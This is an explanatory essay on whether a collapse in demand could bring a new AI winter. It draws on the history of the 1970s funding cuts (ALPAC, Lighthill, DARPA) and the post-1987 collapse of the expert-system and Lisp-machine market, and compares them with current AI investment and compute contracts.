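# Could a sudden collapse in demand start a new AI winter?

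## What is an AI winter, and whose demand can collapse?

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI), research activity and public interest all fall well below their earlier levels. Historians agree that one began in the late 1980s but dispute whether there was another in the 1970s. A new winter is worth considering again because the boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in 2022 is far larger than any before it, and the shares of AI companies have fallen steeply since October 2026. A winter might start with a sudden fall in demand, in which customers stop paying and the loss passes back through the companies that supply them to the laboratories.

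People who talk about an AI winter usually mean a fall in funding, but funding alone is a misleading measure of the field's health. The historian Thomas Haigh makes this point in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). In the 1970s military funding came with more conditions, and any slowdown was worst at a few elite American laboratories, whose members were also the most likely to write memoirs. Yet SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Because joining is easy, membership is better evidence of interest than of work done, but this growth is hard to reconcile with a declining field.

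Research activity shrank after the 1980s boom. Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, hit bottom around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established AI professors left in large numbers. But grants became harder to win, which hurt graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, so the field lost mostly junior people. Any decline today would start from the levels in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey that counts about 101,000 attendees at major AI conferences in 2025 and some 258,000 AI publications in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013.

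Mentions of AI in newspapers and books are one measure of public interest. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) measured the share of New York Times articles that discussed AI between 1986 and 2016, using paid crowd workers to filter out irrelevant passages. The share fell from the start of the 1987 winter to its lowest point in 1995, then rose sharply from late 2009. Mentions in books changed more slowly. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Haigh, Communications of the ACM, 2024) used Google's count of phrases in a large body of English text and found that by 2010 references to AI were less than a third as frequent as at their 1980s peak, and still falling. Newspaper coverage is therefore the better guide to timing. Optimistic articles in the Times outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Newspapers mostly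 stopped writing about AI during a winter, so hostile coverage is weak evidence that a winter has begun.

Changes of name make all these counts less reliable. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) lists the signs of a winter as research funding that dries up, proposals that avoid the term AI, an end to industry investment, cancelled pilot projects and articles explaining why the technology failed. The second sign can appear even when the work continues. In the 1990s companies kept building programs from hand-written rules but called them "business logic", and researchers working on neural networks, the forerunners of today's models, preferred the term "machine learning". Counting uses of "artificial intelligence" therefore makes a winter look more severe than it was.

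### The panel of 1984

Most accounts trace the term to a panel discussion at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the published transcript, shows that some people were already using the phrase "AI Winter", according to Drew McDermott, the Yale researcher who opened the session. The phrase was modeled on nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. McDermott also repeated a joke that *nuclear winter* must be what happens when the money for nuclear weapons runs out.

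McDermott's worst case was set five years in the future. The Strategic Computing Initiative, a large Pentagon programme, would collapse because its self-driving vehicles failed to drive. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build a new kind of intelligent computer, would fail, and the Japanese government would leave computing. Every AI start-up would fail, and large companies such as Texas Instruments would lose interest. Nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott thought both this and a milder version unlikely.

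Roger Schank, also of Yale and the founder of an AI company, was more worried, and described how it could happen. He said large firms, including Xerox, Hewlett-Packard and Exxon, had all set up AI groups, but there were too few trained people, so the groups hired many who had only read a book about AI. These groups would produce less than their employers expected. The companies' presidents would then go over the heads of the Pentagon's research agency and complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense that they had spent millions on AI and had had enough. Schank did not say what would follow. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, a later speaker, took the implied conclusion to be that government research money would disappear once big business was angry, and he disputed it.

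Writers usually repeat a different version of this chain, in which Schank and Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, warn that pessimism will spread from researchers to the press, that funders will then cut their support, and that serious research will end. They tend to cite Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how language researchers should deal with journalists, still relies on Crevier when it credits Schank and Minsky with talk of a winter in the 1970s. Crevier may have drawn on other conversations, but Minsky was not on the 1984 panel, and Schank told the panel that the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant". He said that in twenty years of explaining his work he had met people who assumed computers could do it all already, and that nothing in *Time* or *Newsweek* would change that. He thought the beliefs of big business did matter, because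 big business helped decide what the government favoured.

On Schank's account, the buyers to watch are disappointed companies with political access. John McDermott doubted that disappointment works this way. He had built one of the best-known commercial AI programs, which configured computer orders for the manufacturer DEC. He considered four things customers might get wrong: what the systems could do, how much training it took to build them, how often projects succeeded, and how few mistakes a finished system would make. In each case he expected customers to end up better informed and still interested, provided that a reasonable share of projects worked. An audience member objected that the firms with the least trained staff had both high hopes and a good deal of the money. The collapse that began three years later fit Schank's view of disappointment better than John McDermott's, though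 the transcript is not evidence that any company president complained to the Pentagon.

The most useful contribution came from Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon research agency in question. He set out a range of outcomes:

1. Continued growth: the upsurge goes on for some years, with remarkable results.
2. A shakeout: the industry sheds some of its companies and realigns.
3. A retreat: disillusionment sets in, and the field shrinks back to where it stood four or five years earlier.
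4. A full winter, as in Drew McDermott's worst case.

Ohlander thought anything in between was possible and forecast a shakeout. At the Naval Electronic Systems Command he had seen nearly every computing project run into trouble and many fail, but the government had kept buying because many others succeeded, including some of the most important. He expected the same for AI, with government funding steady or rising. When an audience member recalled that DARPA had dropped its speech-understanding programme in the 1970s, Ohlander put the chances of a repeat at "nil". DARPA was cutting back on AI again before the end of the decade.

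His scale has outlasted his forecast because it grades how far the field falls, whatever the cause. It also helps show how far the field could fall now. Stanford HAI put worldwide corporate investment in AI (mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private funding and public share offerings) at $582 billion in 2025, compared with $361 billion in 2021 and $253 billion in 2022. A return to the 2021 level would be a drop of 38 per cent, and a return to the 2022 level a drop of 56 per cent. Investors would remember either for decades, but measured by investment alone it would still be only a retreat.

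### Who buys what

"Demand for AI" covers purchases by quite different buyers. Some are individuals and firms that pay for AI services. By early 2026, OpenAI had annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of about $25 billion and Anthropic about $19 billion. Stanford HAI took these figures from company statements and press reports and considers them rough. Many users pay nothing. A survey in the same Stanford HAI report estimated that American adults get $172 billion a year in value from generative AI, based on how much money they would accept to go without it for a month. That is far more than they spend on it. How much people use AI and how much they pay for it can therefore change independently.

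The developers are also buyers. They rent compute, the processing power that trains and runs their models, which cost OpenAI about $16 billion in 2025. Much of this capacity belongs to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta), which buy chips and build data centres. Their yearly capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets like these, has more than doubled since ChatGPT appeared. Investors buy AI companies' shares and debt.

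Much of this spending exists only because of other spending. Suppose a law firm pays a developer for a service that checks contracts. The developer rents compute to run the checks, and a cloud company buys chips to supply the compute. If the law firm goes back to checking contracts by hand, the developer no longer needs that compute and the cloud company no longer needs chips to supply it. Economists call this derived demand, because the demand for chips derives from the demand for contract checking.

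Buyers further up the supply chain have to guess future demand. In September 2025 OpenAI signed a contract to buy $300 billion of computing capacity from the cloud company Oracle over five years, starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, more than twice OpenAI's annualised revenue in early 2026. A developer bases orders this large on what it expects its customers to spend later, so if it lowers that forecast, it may cancel future orders before any customers leave.

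Governments are mostly outside the chain because they pay for research without needing to sell the result. China is a partial exception: its state-backed investment funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. It is hard to say how much of today's research depends on government money. According to Stanford HAI, universities, which rely heavily on public grants, produced 68 per cent of AI publications in 2024, while industry produced under 12 per cent. But papers are a poor measure of what companies do. Industry's contribution to the hundred most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, while its share of notable new models kept growing. Schank's chain linked corporate customers to government funders, and it was convincing in 1984 because the government was paying for so much of the science.

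### Four different falls

A fall in share prices means investors value existing companies less. It doesn't reduce the cash a company already has, but it makes raising new money more expensive. An investment bust is a sharp fall in spending on AI companies, chips and data centres. Share prices can fall without an investment bust, since a hyperscaler that buys chips with profits from its other businesses can keep ordering them while its shares fall.

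A demand collapse is an absolute fall, within about a year, in what buyers spend on AI. If spending doubled last year and grows by a fifth this year, many investors will be badly disappointed, but demand has not collapsed. Investment can also fall while the market grows, as it did between 2021 and 2023, when the corporate investment that Stanford HAI tracks dropped by 44 per cent, from $361 billion to $201 billion. More than half of the drop came from mergers and acquisitions, so it was milder than the total suggests, and the figure doesn't measure spending on chips. ChatGPT was released during this period, AI publications kept rising, and hardly anyone remembers those years as a winter.

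Spending can also collapse while use grows. If the price of a task falls by 80 per cent and people run three times as many tasks, sellers' revenue falls by 40 per cent. That would badly hurt a developer with a compute contract to honour, but it would not have to stop research. At the 1984 panel, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University hoped for something similar, an "AI dusk" in which the bubble became smaller and less fragile and the researchers stayed. He compared it to biotechnology, where companies had survived the extravagant claims of a few years before and many had gone back to solid research.

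Research can also lose its funding when it has no market. Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that AI had produced almost nothing with clear commercial potential in its first decades, so it depended on a handful of government sponsors, any of whom could do serious damage by changing their minds.

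## Did governments cause a winter by withdrawing money between 1966 and 1974?

Between 1966 and 1974, government bodies in the United States and Britain cut or ended funding for several kinds of AI research. The laboratories that lost money suffered, but the field as a whole kept growing, so the cuts did not cause a winter. Popular histories usually list four cuts. American agencies largely stopped funding machine translation after a critical review, Congress restricted what the Pentagon could fund, the Pentagon's research agency stopped supporting speech understanding at Carnegie Mellon University, and Britain's research council lost confidence in AI after a report by the mathematician James Lighthill. Good figures for the amount withdrawn are scarce in all four cases, and the best-known figure, $20 million for machine translation, does not measure the money withdrawn.

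### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

By the early 1960s the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) were paying for research on translating Russian by computer. In 1963 they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put the agencies' spending over about ten years at $19.8 million, of which Defense had paid $11.9 million, the NSF $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million. The agencies hoped for a program that would turn foreign technical text into accurate English, and eventually into English as good as an American scientist would write.

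Machine translation did not match human translation on quality or cost. One test compared three versions of the same Russian documents: raw computer output, computer output corrected by a human editor, and an ordinary human translation. With physics texts, readers of the raw output were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than readers of the human translation, and scored 29 per cent lower on comprehension. Editing narrowed the gap but used up the savings. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost about $36 per thousand Russian words, while outside translators charged $33. A separate government translation service charged $16 per thousand English words, and science editors who ranked ten sample documents tended to prefer its work.

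ALPAC also found little need for machine translation. The government's translation service had about 4,000 translators under contract and used some 300 of them in an average month. All government translation cost roughly $13 million a year, and the committee was puzzled that agencies would spend so much to mechanise a trade with fewer than 5,000 workers. It said a pressing need might have changed its attitude. The agencies were paying for a product that did not work and would have had only a small market even if it had worked.

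Even so, the committee wanted the agencies to support computational linguistics, the study of language with the help of computers, as a science in its own right. Some of the academy's reviewers feared that readers would miss this and that the agencies would cut all funding for research on language, so Pierce wrote an extra statement recommending $2.5 million to $3 million a year for four or five research centres. This was more than the average of about $2 million a year that the agencies had spent on machine translation, but it was for different work.

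The reviewers had good reason to worry, because most funded research on language processing at the time aimed at full machine translation (Hutchins 1996), and few groups could easily present themselves as doing something else. By 1967 only a few American institutions still had translation projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA (Nelson 1967, in *Science*). The translation company Pangeanic also lists Wayne State University, and considers the report's impact exaggerated because American research did not stop suddenly.

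The $20 million often cited in accounts of this episode is what the agencies had spent before the report came out, not what they withdrew. According to ALPAC, the armed services together spent about $0.9 million on machine translation in fiscal year 1963, $2.4 million in 1964 and $1.0 million in 1965, so even with the NSF's grants included, the yearly loss can't have been more than a few million dollars. That was enough to end most of the work because researchers had hardly any other source of funding.

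### The Mansfield Amendment

American AI research outside translation depended mostly on one customer, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). By one estimate that Haigh cites in Communications of the ACM, ARPA spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. ARPA funded well-connected groups without formal competition and didn't ask for particular results. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT, funded it generously and later returned to work there.

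Researchers made very broad promises in this period. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to do any job in an organisation. The roboticist Hans Moravec later said that researchers who delivered less than they had promised ARPA felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more.

The change in the rules had little to do with any of this. During the Vietnam War, many in Congress thought the military had too much influence over university research. In 1969 Congress adopted an amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, that barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct or apparent link to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording the following year. Some accounts, including Haigh's, instead give 1973 as the date of the law that restricted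 ARPA. That date fits the period when the AI laboratories felt the effects, since by 1974 they were finding money hard to get.

The gap of four or five years suggests that the law alone didn't force the cuts. If it had, they should have come at once and eased when Congress relaxed the wording. ARPA's managers had to decide which projects counted as military, and they seem to have become less generous as they lost patience with AI. Moravec told Daniel Crevier that some managers talked of teaching researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing. His recollection of office talk doesn't establish how many contracts they cut or by how much. ARPA went on funding AI, with more conditions attached, while the NSF took over more of the responsibility for basic research.

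Good results would have only partly protected AI researchers from the amendment, because Congress was not judging their results. A law passed today could also reduce demand for reasons unrelated to whether the technology works.

### Speech understanding at Carnegie Mellon

In 1971 ARPA began a five-year programme to build computers that understood speech. Carnegie Mellon was one of several contractors. The programme's modest written goal was a system that could recognise sentences from a limited vocabulary in near real time, but ARPA hoped for a machine that could take spoken commands from a pilot.

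Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the written goal. Its builders stored a great deal of information in advance about which sentences a speaker might say, so it worked only when the words came in an order the system could handle. A pilot in difficulty could not be expected to stick to those word orders. In the usual account, the agency felt duped by the researchers and cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract in 1974.

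It is doubtful that funding stopped in 1974, because Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, including HARPY, when the programme ended in 1976. More likely, the agency let the programme finish and then declined to fund another. The result for the researchers was much the same, but a refusal to renew is weaker evidence of a sudden panic than a cancellation would be. The episode also shows that a supplier can come close to meeting a specification and still lose the customer if the customer wanted something the specification left out.

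### Lighthill and the Science Research Council

British AI also had a dominant customer, the Science Research Council, which was the main funder of university science in Britain (McCarthy, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*). A large grant from the council helped set up Edinburgh University's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, under Donald Michie. By the early 1970s the department was quarrelling over administration and access to computers, and both Edinburgh and Sussex, the other main centre, wanted money for expensive American machines. The council worried about the cost, according to *Brain boxes*, an account by the Royal Society's archivist for modern records (Bushell, 2025).

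The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, commissioned an independent review from Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics who had never worked in AI. Some popular histories wrongly say that Parliament commissioned it. Lighthill worked on the review for 39 days and charged £491.40. The review's independence is open to question. Drawing on Lighthill's own papers, Agar (2020) concludes in *What is science for?* that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. Haigh goes further and writes that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing Michie's funding.

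Agar's evidence makes the stronger reading plausible but does not settle it. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill wrote that the report had allowed Edinburgh to reorganise, with its main AI work going well "while Michie moved to the sidelines". Lighthill welcomed that result in 1982, but it may or may not have been the aim in 1971. He also had his own reason to criticise AI. Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stayed close to practical problems, and much of AI did not.

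The council published Lighthill's review in 1973 with four replies (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The *Lighthill Report* divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them, which Lighthill called building robots but which also included chess programs and general problem-solving. He thought automation and brain modelling had disappointed people but had produced some respectable results, while the bridge had largely failed. Without the bridge, he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field.

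Lighthill's main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches for a solution by trying out sequences of steps has to consider many more sequences as the problem grows. With ten choices at each step, there are a million possible sequences after six steps and ten billion after ten. Faster computers help very little with such growth. Some programs got round it because people had given them detailed knowledge of the particular problem, and Lighthill took this as a serious setback for anyone hoping to build general intelligence. He contrasted it with letters scientists had sent him in 1972, which raised the possibility of general-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and of machines cleverer than people by 2000.

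Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that the whole point of the research Lighthill wanted to drop was to find out how to search intelligently. He also argued that studying how programs could use human knowledge was no less scientific because the knowledge came from humans. This was a good answer to the claim that the work had no purpose, but Sutherland accepted that nobody could know whether it would succeed.

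The replies did less to help the case for funding. Michie defended his department and asked for better computers. But Christopher Longuet-Higgins, also at Edinburgh, and Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, mostly agreed with Lighthill. Even Sutherland thought Britain had too few first-class researchers to make good use of a million pounds at once, and proposed long-term support for a few able people instead. Lighthill had observed that scientists with military sponsors tend to avoid disagreeing in public, hoping to protect their total funding, but the British researchers disagreed in a volume that their main funder had published.

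Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and the published version left out his comments on particular British projects, so the report doesn't show how much the council later withheld. Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. The introduction to an online edition of the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" that lasted almost a decade, until a meeting in 1982 led to new government support through the Alvey programme. But research continued at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex, so accounts that say Lighthill ended British AI are exaggerated. Lighthill also used ALPAC's findings to support his own, citing machine translation as the field's most notorious disappointment, so a bad review in one country made it easier to write a broader one in another.

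### Haigh's case against a first winter

Many accounts combine these episodes into a "first AI winter" that lasted from 1974 to 1980. Haigh thinks this version comes more from online summaries than from scholarly history. His main evidence against it is the growth of the interest group SIGART, whose membership doubled between 1969 and 1973 and then almost tripled by mid-1978. Its parent body, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so AI was also growing faster than computing as a whole. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

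Haigh also found that mentions of "artificial intelligence" in Google's phrase counts grew steadily from 1970 to 1980. They had stalled in the mid-1960s, which historians of the field tend to remember as a golden age. People seem to remember years as good or bad according to how a few laboratories fared rather than how widely interest in the subject spread.

However, membership is a poor guide to funding. SIGART's bulletin later described a good part of the AI community as people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Some of the new members may have been students trained on the generous grants of the 1960s. If total funding had stayed the same from 1973 to 1978 while the number of people wanting a share grew in line with SIGART's membership, the money per person would have fallen by almost two-thirds. Researchers at MIT or Stanford could then have accurately remembered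 those years as a time of hardship even if no sponsor had cut its total budget.

The figures are also a poor guide to Britain, because the ACM is an American society. The case for a national AI winter in the 1970s is strongest in Britain, because basic AI research there lost both funding and official confidence for most of a decade. Such a winter would have been limited to one country and mainly to one part of the field.

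Haigh's argument holds for the field as a whole, because a winter requires interest and research to shrink as well as funding. Conference attendance, which takes more commitment than paying a subscription, also supports him: nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the research institute SRI still dominated the programme, so the elite laboratories had come through the cuts in reasonable shape.

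### A market with very few buyers

Machine translation after 1966 is the closest of these cases to a demand collapse. Three agencies made up most of the American market, and they had jointly commissioned a review of the field. Once they lost confidence, their suppliers had almost no other buyers, and most of the projects ended within about a year. The other American cuts were slower. The Mansfield Amendment took several years to take full effect, and the speech programme seems to have lasted its planned five years.

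The agencies could leave easily because they were mostly paying for the prospect of a useful product. The Air Force did use machine translation, for about 100,000 Russian words a day in the summer of 1964, but human translators could provide the same service more cheaply. Other sponsors had no working service to lose, so if an expert persuaded them that success was decades away, they could stop paying without disrupting their own work. By contrast, a company that relies on an AI system every day has to find a replacement before it can cancel.

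Because AI research depended on a few buyers, funding could also return quickly. The British government resumed its support in the early 1980s with the £350 million Alvey programme, which covered computing more widely, and DARPA was again a generous sponsor until it made further cuts at the end of the decade. AI developers now sell to many firms and individuals, so no single official could end their business with one decision. But the developers' own suppliers still have few buyers. Oracle's $300 billion computing contract, for instance, depends on OpenAI alone.

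The funding cuts of the 1960s and 1970s also had little effect on the companies that supplied the researchers. ALPAC noted that spending on language processing had played only a minor part in the development of computer hardware, which manufacturers had mostly paid for themselves. When the translation projects closed, the manufacturers kept selling computers to their many other customers.

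## Why did the market for expert systems and Lisp machines collapse after 1987?

Some companies of the 1980s sold only AI, unlike the computer manufacturers of the 1960s. Their products were expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules from human specialists, and Lisp machines, expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the main language of American AI research. Orders for Lisp machines weakened in the second half of 1986, as cheaper general-purpose computers became good enough for the same work. The leading expert-system companies ran into trouble in 1987 and 1988 because customers found the software expensive to maintain and hard to connect to their other systems. The Pentagon cut its own AI programme soon afterwards. This collapse is the closest precedent for an AI winter that began with customers buying less, although some of those customers were spending government money.

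### How an expert system worked

An expert system has a store of facts, a list of if-then rules and an inference engine, a program that works out what follows from them. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, gives an example from MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics. If a patient has meningitis that may be bacterial, no organisms were visible in the stained culture, and the patient has serious burns, MYCIN concludes that there is some evidence for the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Other rules can use that conclusion as a condition, so the engine can build a long argument out of short steps.

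Knowledge engineers wrote the rules. As Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM, they interviewed an expert, drafted some rules and ran them on test cases. When the system got a case wrong, they followed the chain of rules back to the mistake and asked the expert what to change. The engine contained no medical knowledge, so the Stanford group could take out MYCIN's rules and reuse the rest for other subjects. Many of the start-ups sold such empty systems, called shells, and left customers to add the rules. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who co-founded three AI companies, maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. His claim appealed to firms whose specialists were scarce and expensive.

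XCON, John McDermott's program for the computer manufacturer DEC, was the standard example of an expert system. Customers ordered DEC's VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and XCON turned each order into a complete configuration that the factory could build. Its first version had 480 rules. Textbooks and magazines credited it with replacing a lengthy checking process and cutting months off delivery times.

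Some accounts put XCON's savings at $40 million a year, others at $40 million over six years. The yearly figure is better supported, since Haigh attributes it to DEC itself, though it covers XCON and a related system together. The lower figure, less than $7 million a year, is also hard to reconcile with DEC's later spending. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, and if each cost $100,000 a year, together they would have cost nearly that much. But DEC had reasons to give a high estimate, since it sold computers for AI work and had bought a tenth of Carnegie Group, McDermott's AI company.

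Like XCON, the expert system that the software company Inference built for American Express was a success. It helped staff decide whether to approve credit-card purchases. The prototype took six months to build and had 520 rules. Phillips reports that the productivity gain alone gave American Express a return of 45 to 67 per cent on its investment. Some expert systems did work, so a complete failure of the technology can't explain the market's collapse.

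### A small market with large forecasts

Phillips puts sales of expert systems at $74 million in 1985. Lisp machines brought in about $85 million that year and $200 million in 1986, of which Symbolics, the largest manufacturer, had 58 per cent. Wider definitions of AI gave much larger totals. The Los Angeles Times article *Micro Expert Systems Hopes Artificial Intelligence Is a Smart Move*, from late 1987, reports a count by the newsletter editor Harvey Newquist of about 450 AI companies, very few of them profitable, with combined revenue of $1 billion. Phillips warns that reputable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year.

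Forecasts were far higher. The Los Angeles Times' *Software Gang Puts ‘Experts’ in the Office* reported a prediction that industry revenue would rise from $245 million in 1987 to $570 million in 1989 and $810 million in 1990. The trade newsletter that published Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) came up with much less. It estimated that American companies selling tools for building expert systems took $67.5 million from these products in 1988 and $80.5 million in 1989. Its editors admitted that their method was "less than scientific", and the research company Ovum had figures about twice as high. But even double the newsletter's 1989 estimate would be less than a third of the forecast for that year. (The forecast may have counted more kinds of product.)

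If these estimates are even roughly comparable, spending on expert-system software hardly changed between 1985 and 1988. In that case, demand hadn't collapsed, but the lack of growth was ruinous for companies that had hired people and rented buildings expecting roughly a tenfold increase. Symbolics signed ten-year leases on offices in Massachusetts and Los Angeles in 1986 and later struggled to sublet them. Investors had expected similar growth. When the expert-system company Teknowledge went public in March 1986, its shares sold for 81 times its annualised operating earnings.

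### Symbolics and Teknowledge

Demand for Lisp machines did collapse. In May 1986 the Los Angeles Times described Symbolics as a fast-growing company with 880 employees, whose six-month revenue was 73 per cent higher than a year earlier. By the autumn it was losing money heavily. The revenue figures below come from *Symbolics, Inc*, a study by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues of why the company failed, and Tech Monitor reported the Teknowledge figure for 1987. Some staff numbers are estimates based on announced layoffs.

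| Year to about June | Symbolics, products | Symbolics, services | Symbolics, staff | Teknowledge, sales | Teknowledge, staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6m | $12.6m | 880 (May 1986) | – | – |
| 1987 | $82.1m | $21.6m | about 780 (after cuts in January 1987) | about $20.5m | – |
| 1988 | $55.6m | $25.5m | about 660 (after cuts in January 1988) | $14.4m | about 140 (after cuts in early 1988) |

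Symbolics' product sales fell by 19 per cent in one year and by another 32 per cent in the next. Its income from training, consulting and other services doubled over the same two years, so customers evidently kept using the machines they had while buying far fewer new ones. The company dismissed 160 people in January 1987 to cut costs while orders were weak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Symbolics Lays Off 40 Workers in Chatsworth*. A year later it had 730 employees and planned to cut a tenth of them, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. In late 1988 it made its first quarterly profit in two years, which the Los Angeles Times' *Symbolics Posts Profit for 1st Time in 2 Years* attributed to cost cutting, but it never regained its earlier size.

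Teknowledge's decline started later and was steeper. In early 1988 it announced that it would lay off 60 of its 200 employees and close its direct sales operation. The company blamed shrinking revenue from its tools, high development and marketing costs, and pressure on prices, Tech Monitor reported. It had $34 million in working capital and no debt, but it lost $9.7 million on sales of $14.4 million in the year to June 1988. In the following quarter its sales were $1.7 million, down 62 per cent from a year earlier, according to Tech Monitor, and it agreed to merge with a robotics company whose shareholders would own most of the combined firm.

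The decline hit companies at different times. Jeffcoate (1988), an analyst at Ovum, found that all four of the leading American software start-ups had made losses and cut staff in 1987–88. One of them, IntelliCorp, recovered and earned almost $1 million on revenue of $22 million in 1989, its last profitable year. In 1990 it began moving away from its main product, which depended on Lisp. Phillips writes that customers became confused and stopped buying.

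### Cheaper computers, from 1986

Researchers built Lisp machines because ordinary computers of the 1970s ran Lisp badly. A Lisp program on the PDP-10, a machine common in AI laboratories, could use only about 262,000 memory locations, and users had to share the processor. Researchers at MIT designed a computer for a single user, with more memory and built-in instructions for common Lisp operations. It also labeled each piece of data by type, such as number or list, so that the hardware could catch many errors. Russell Noftsker, a founder of Symbolics, claimed that programmers were ten times as productive on the company's machines.

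Makers of specialised computers have to improve them as fast as mass-market manufacturers improve theirs, but with far fewer sales to pay for the work. By the mid-1980s, workstations from Sun and DEC could run Lisp well enough for many customers. Phillips judges that a Symbolics machine was still much better than a Sun but cost about twice as much. Symbolics cut its price from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, and Texas Instruments, which could afford to lose money on its own Lisp machines, pushed prices down further.

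The software companies then moved from Lisp to C, a language that ran on most computers. Teknowledge announced at the end of 1985 that it would write its products in C, and others followed. Tech Monitor blamed the Symbolics layoffs of January 1987 on the "sudden rush" to rewrite AI tools in C. Many customers' demand for Lisp machines was derived demand, because they had bought one to run expert-system software that ran on little else. Once that software ran on a Sun workstation, they could stop buying Lisp machines and still use expert systems, much as customers today could switch to cheaper AI models without giving up AI.

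Graylin and colleagues consider competition from Sun the most important reason for the sudden fall, but they also think Symbolics had run out of customers. By 1988 there were about 7,000 Lisp machines in the world, and Newquist suspected that they outnumbered experienced Lisp programmers. Symbolics made matters worse by refusing for years to sell its software, which many customers admired, without the hardware. Its smaller rival Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. In 1989 Xerox shut down Envos, the company it had spun out a year earlier to sell its Lisp machines, and took the products back. Texas Instruments stopped selling its machines in 1991, and Symbolics went bankrupt in January 1993.

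### Maintenance and integration, from about 1987

Companies that bought expert systems to save on experts found that they had to hire specialists to maintain the software. The rules described a business as it was when they were written, so new products or policies meant writing and testing more rules. DEC could afford 59 people for this work, but most companies could not, and a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages.

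Expert systems were also difficult to connect to a firm's other software. They usually needed information from the company's databases, but the early products were written in Lisp and the databases were not. Corporate computing departments had few Lisp programmers and didn't want another language to support. Phillips concludes that very few of the expert systems of the 1980s ever went into regular use. Cutter Information Corp., by contrast, reported in early 1990 that several hundred fairly large systems and several thousand smaller ones were working. Both could be right if companies built many more prototypes than they put into service, as a former director of technical marketing at the software firm Neuron Data remembered customers doing.

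The sellers had underestimated how much help customers would need. In the second half of 1985, half of Teknowledge's sales came from services and only a quarter from software. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but a consultant can work for only one client at a time, so the business was much less profitable than investors had expected.

Cheaper competitors also appeared. IntelliCorp's main product cost $60,000, and Teknowledge's simpler shell cost $12,000. By 1988 Paperback Software was selling a basic shell for personal computers for $99, and by early 1990 it had sold about 60,000 copies, many of them to schools. Teknowledge had to cut the planned price of its next product by 65 per cent. Vendors could therefore lose revenue even as more people bought expert-system software.

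A few suppliers failed for reasons that had little to do with the technology. Applied Expert Systems sold a financial-planning program, mainly to the insurance company Travelers. When Congress changed the tax code and eliminated the tax shelters Travelers had been selling, Travelers dropped the program. Phillips writes that Applied Expert Systems' revenue fell from $8–9 million to $2 million in a day.

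Some customers remained interested in expert systems despite their disappointment with the early suppliers. According to Cutter Information Corp., sales of tools for mainframes, the large computers that held companies' central records, doubled from $11 million in 1988 to $22 million in 1989. Firms were standardising on software that ran on all their computers, and sellers without a mainframe version struggled. Cutter announced in its newsletter that "the AI winter is over". It had an interest in good news because its readers managed expert systems, and it was wrong about AI as a whole. But its sales estimates suggest that the winter began at least as much with customers changing suppliers as with customers giving up on expert systems.

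Relational databases, which store records in linked tables, reached the market at about the same time as expert systems. They too began as a bold academic idea of doubtful practicality, and start-ups with close ties to universities turned them into products. Haigh contrasts their success with the failure of expert systems, which he attributes to the trouble most companies had developing the skills to use them. Every company also had records to store, and the same database program could handle payroll, orders or stock. But each customer for an expert system had to write its rules, the most valuable part, from scratch. Oracle, a database start-up of that period, is now among the largest suppliers of computing capacity to AI developers.

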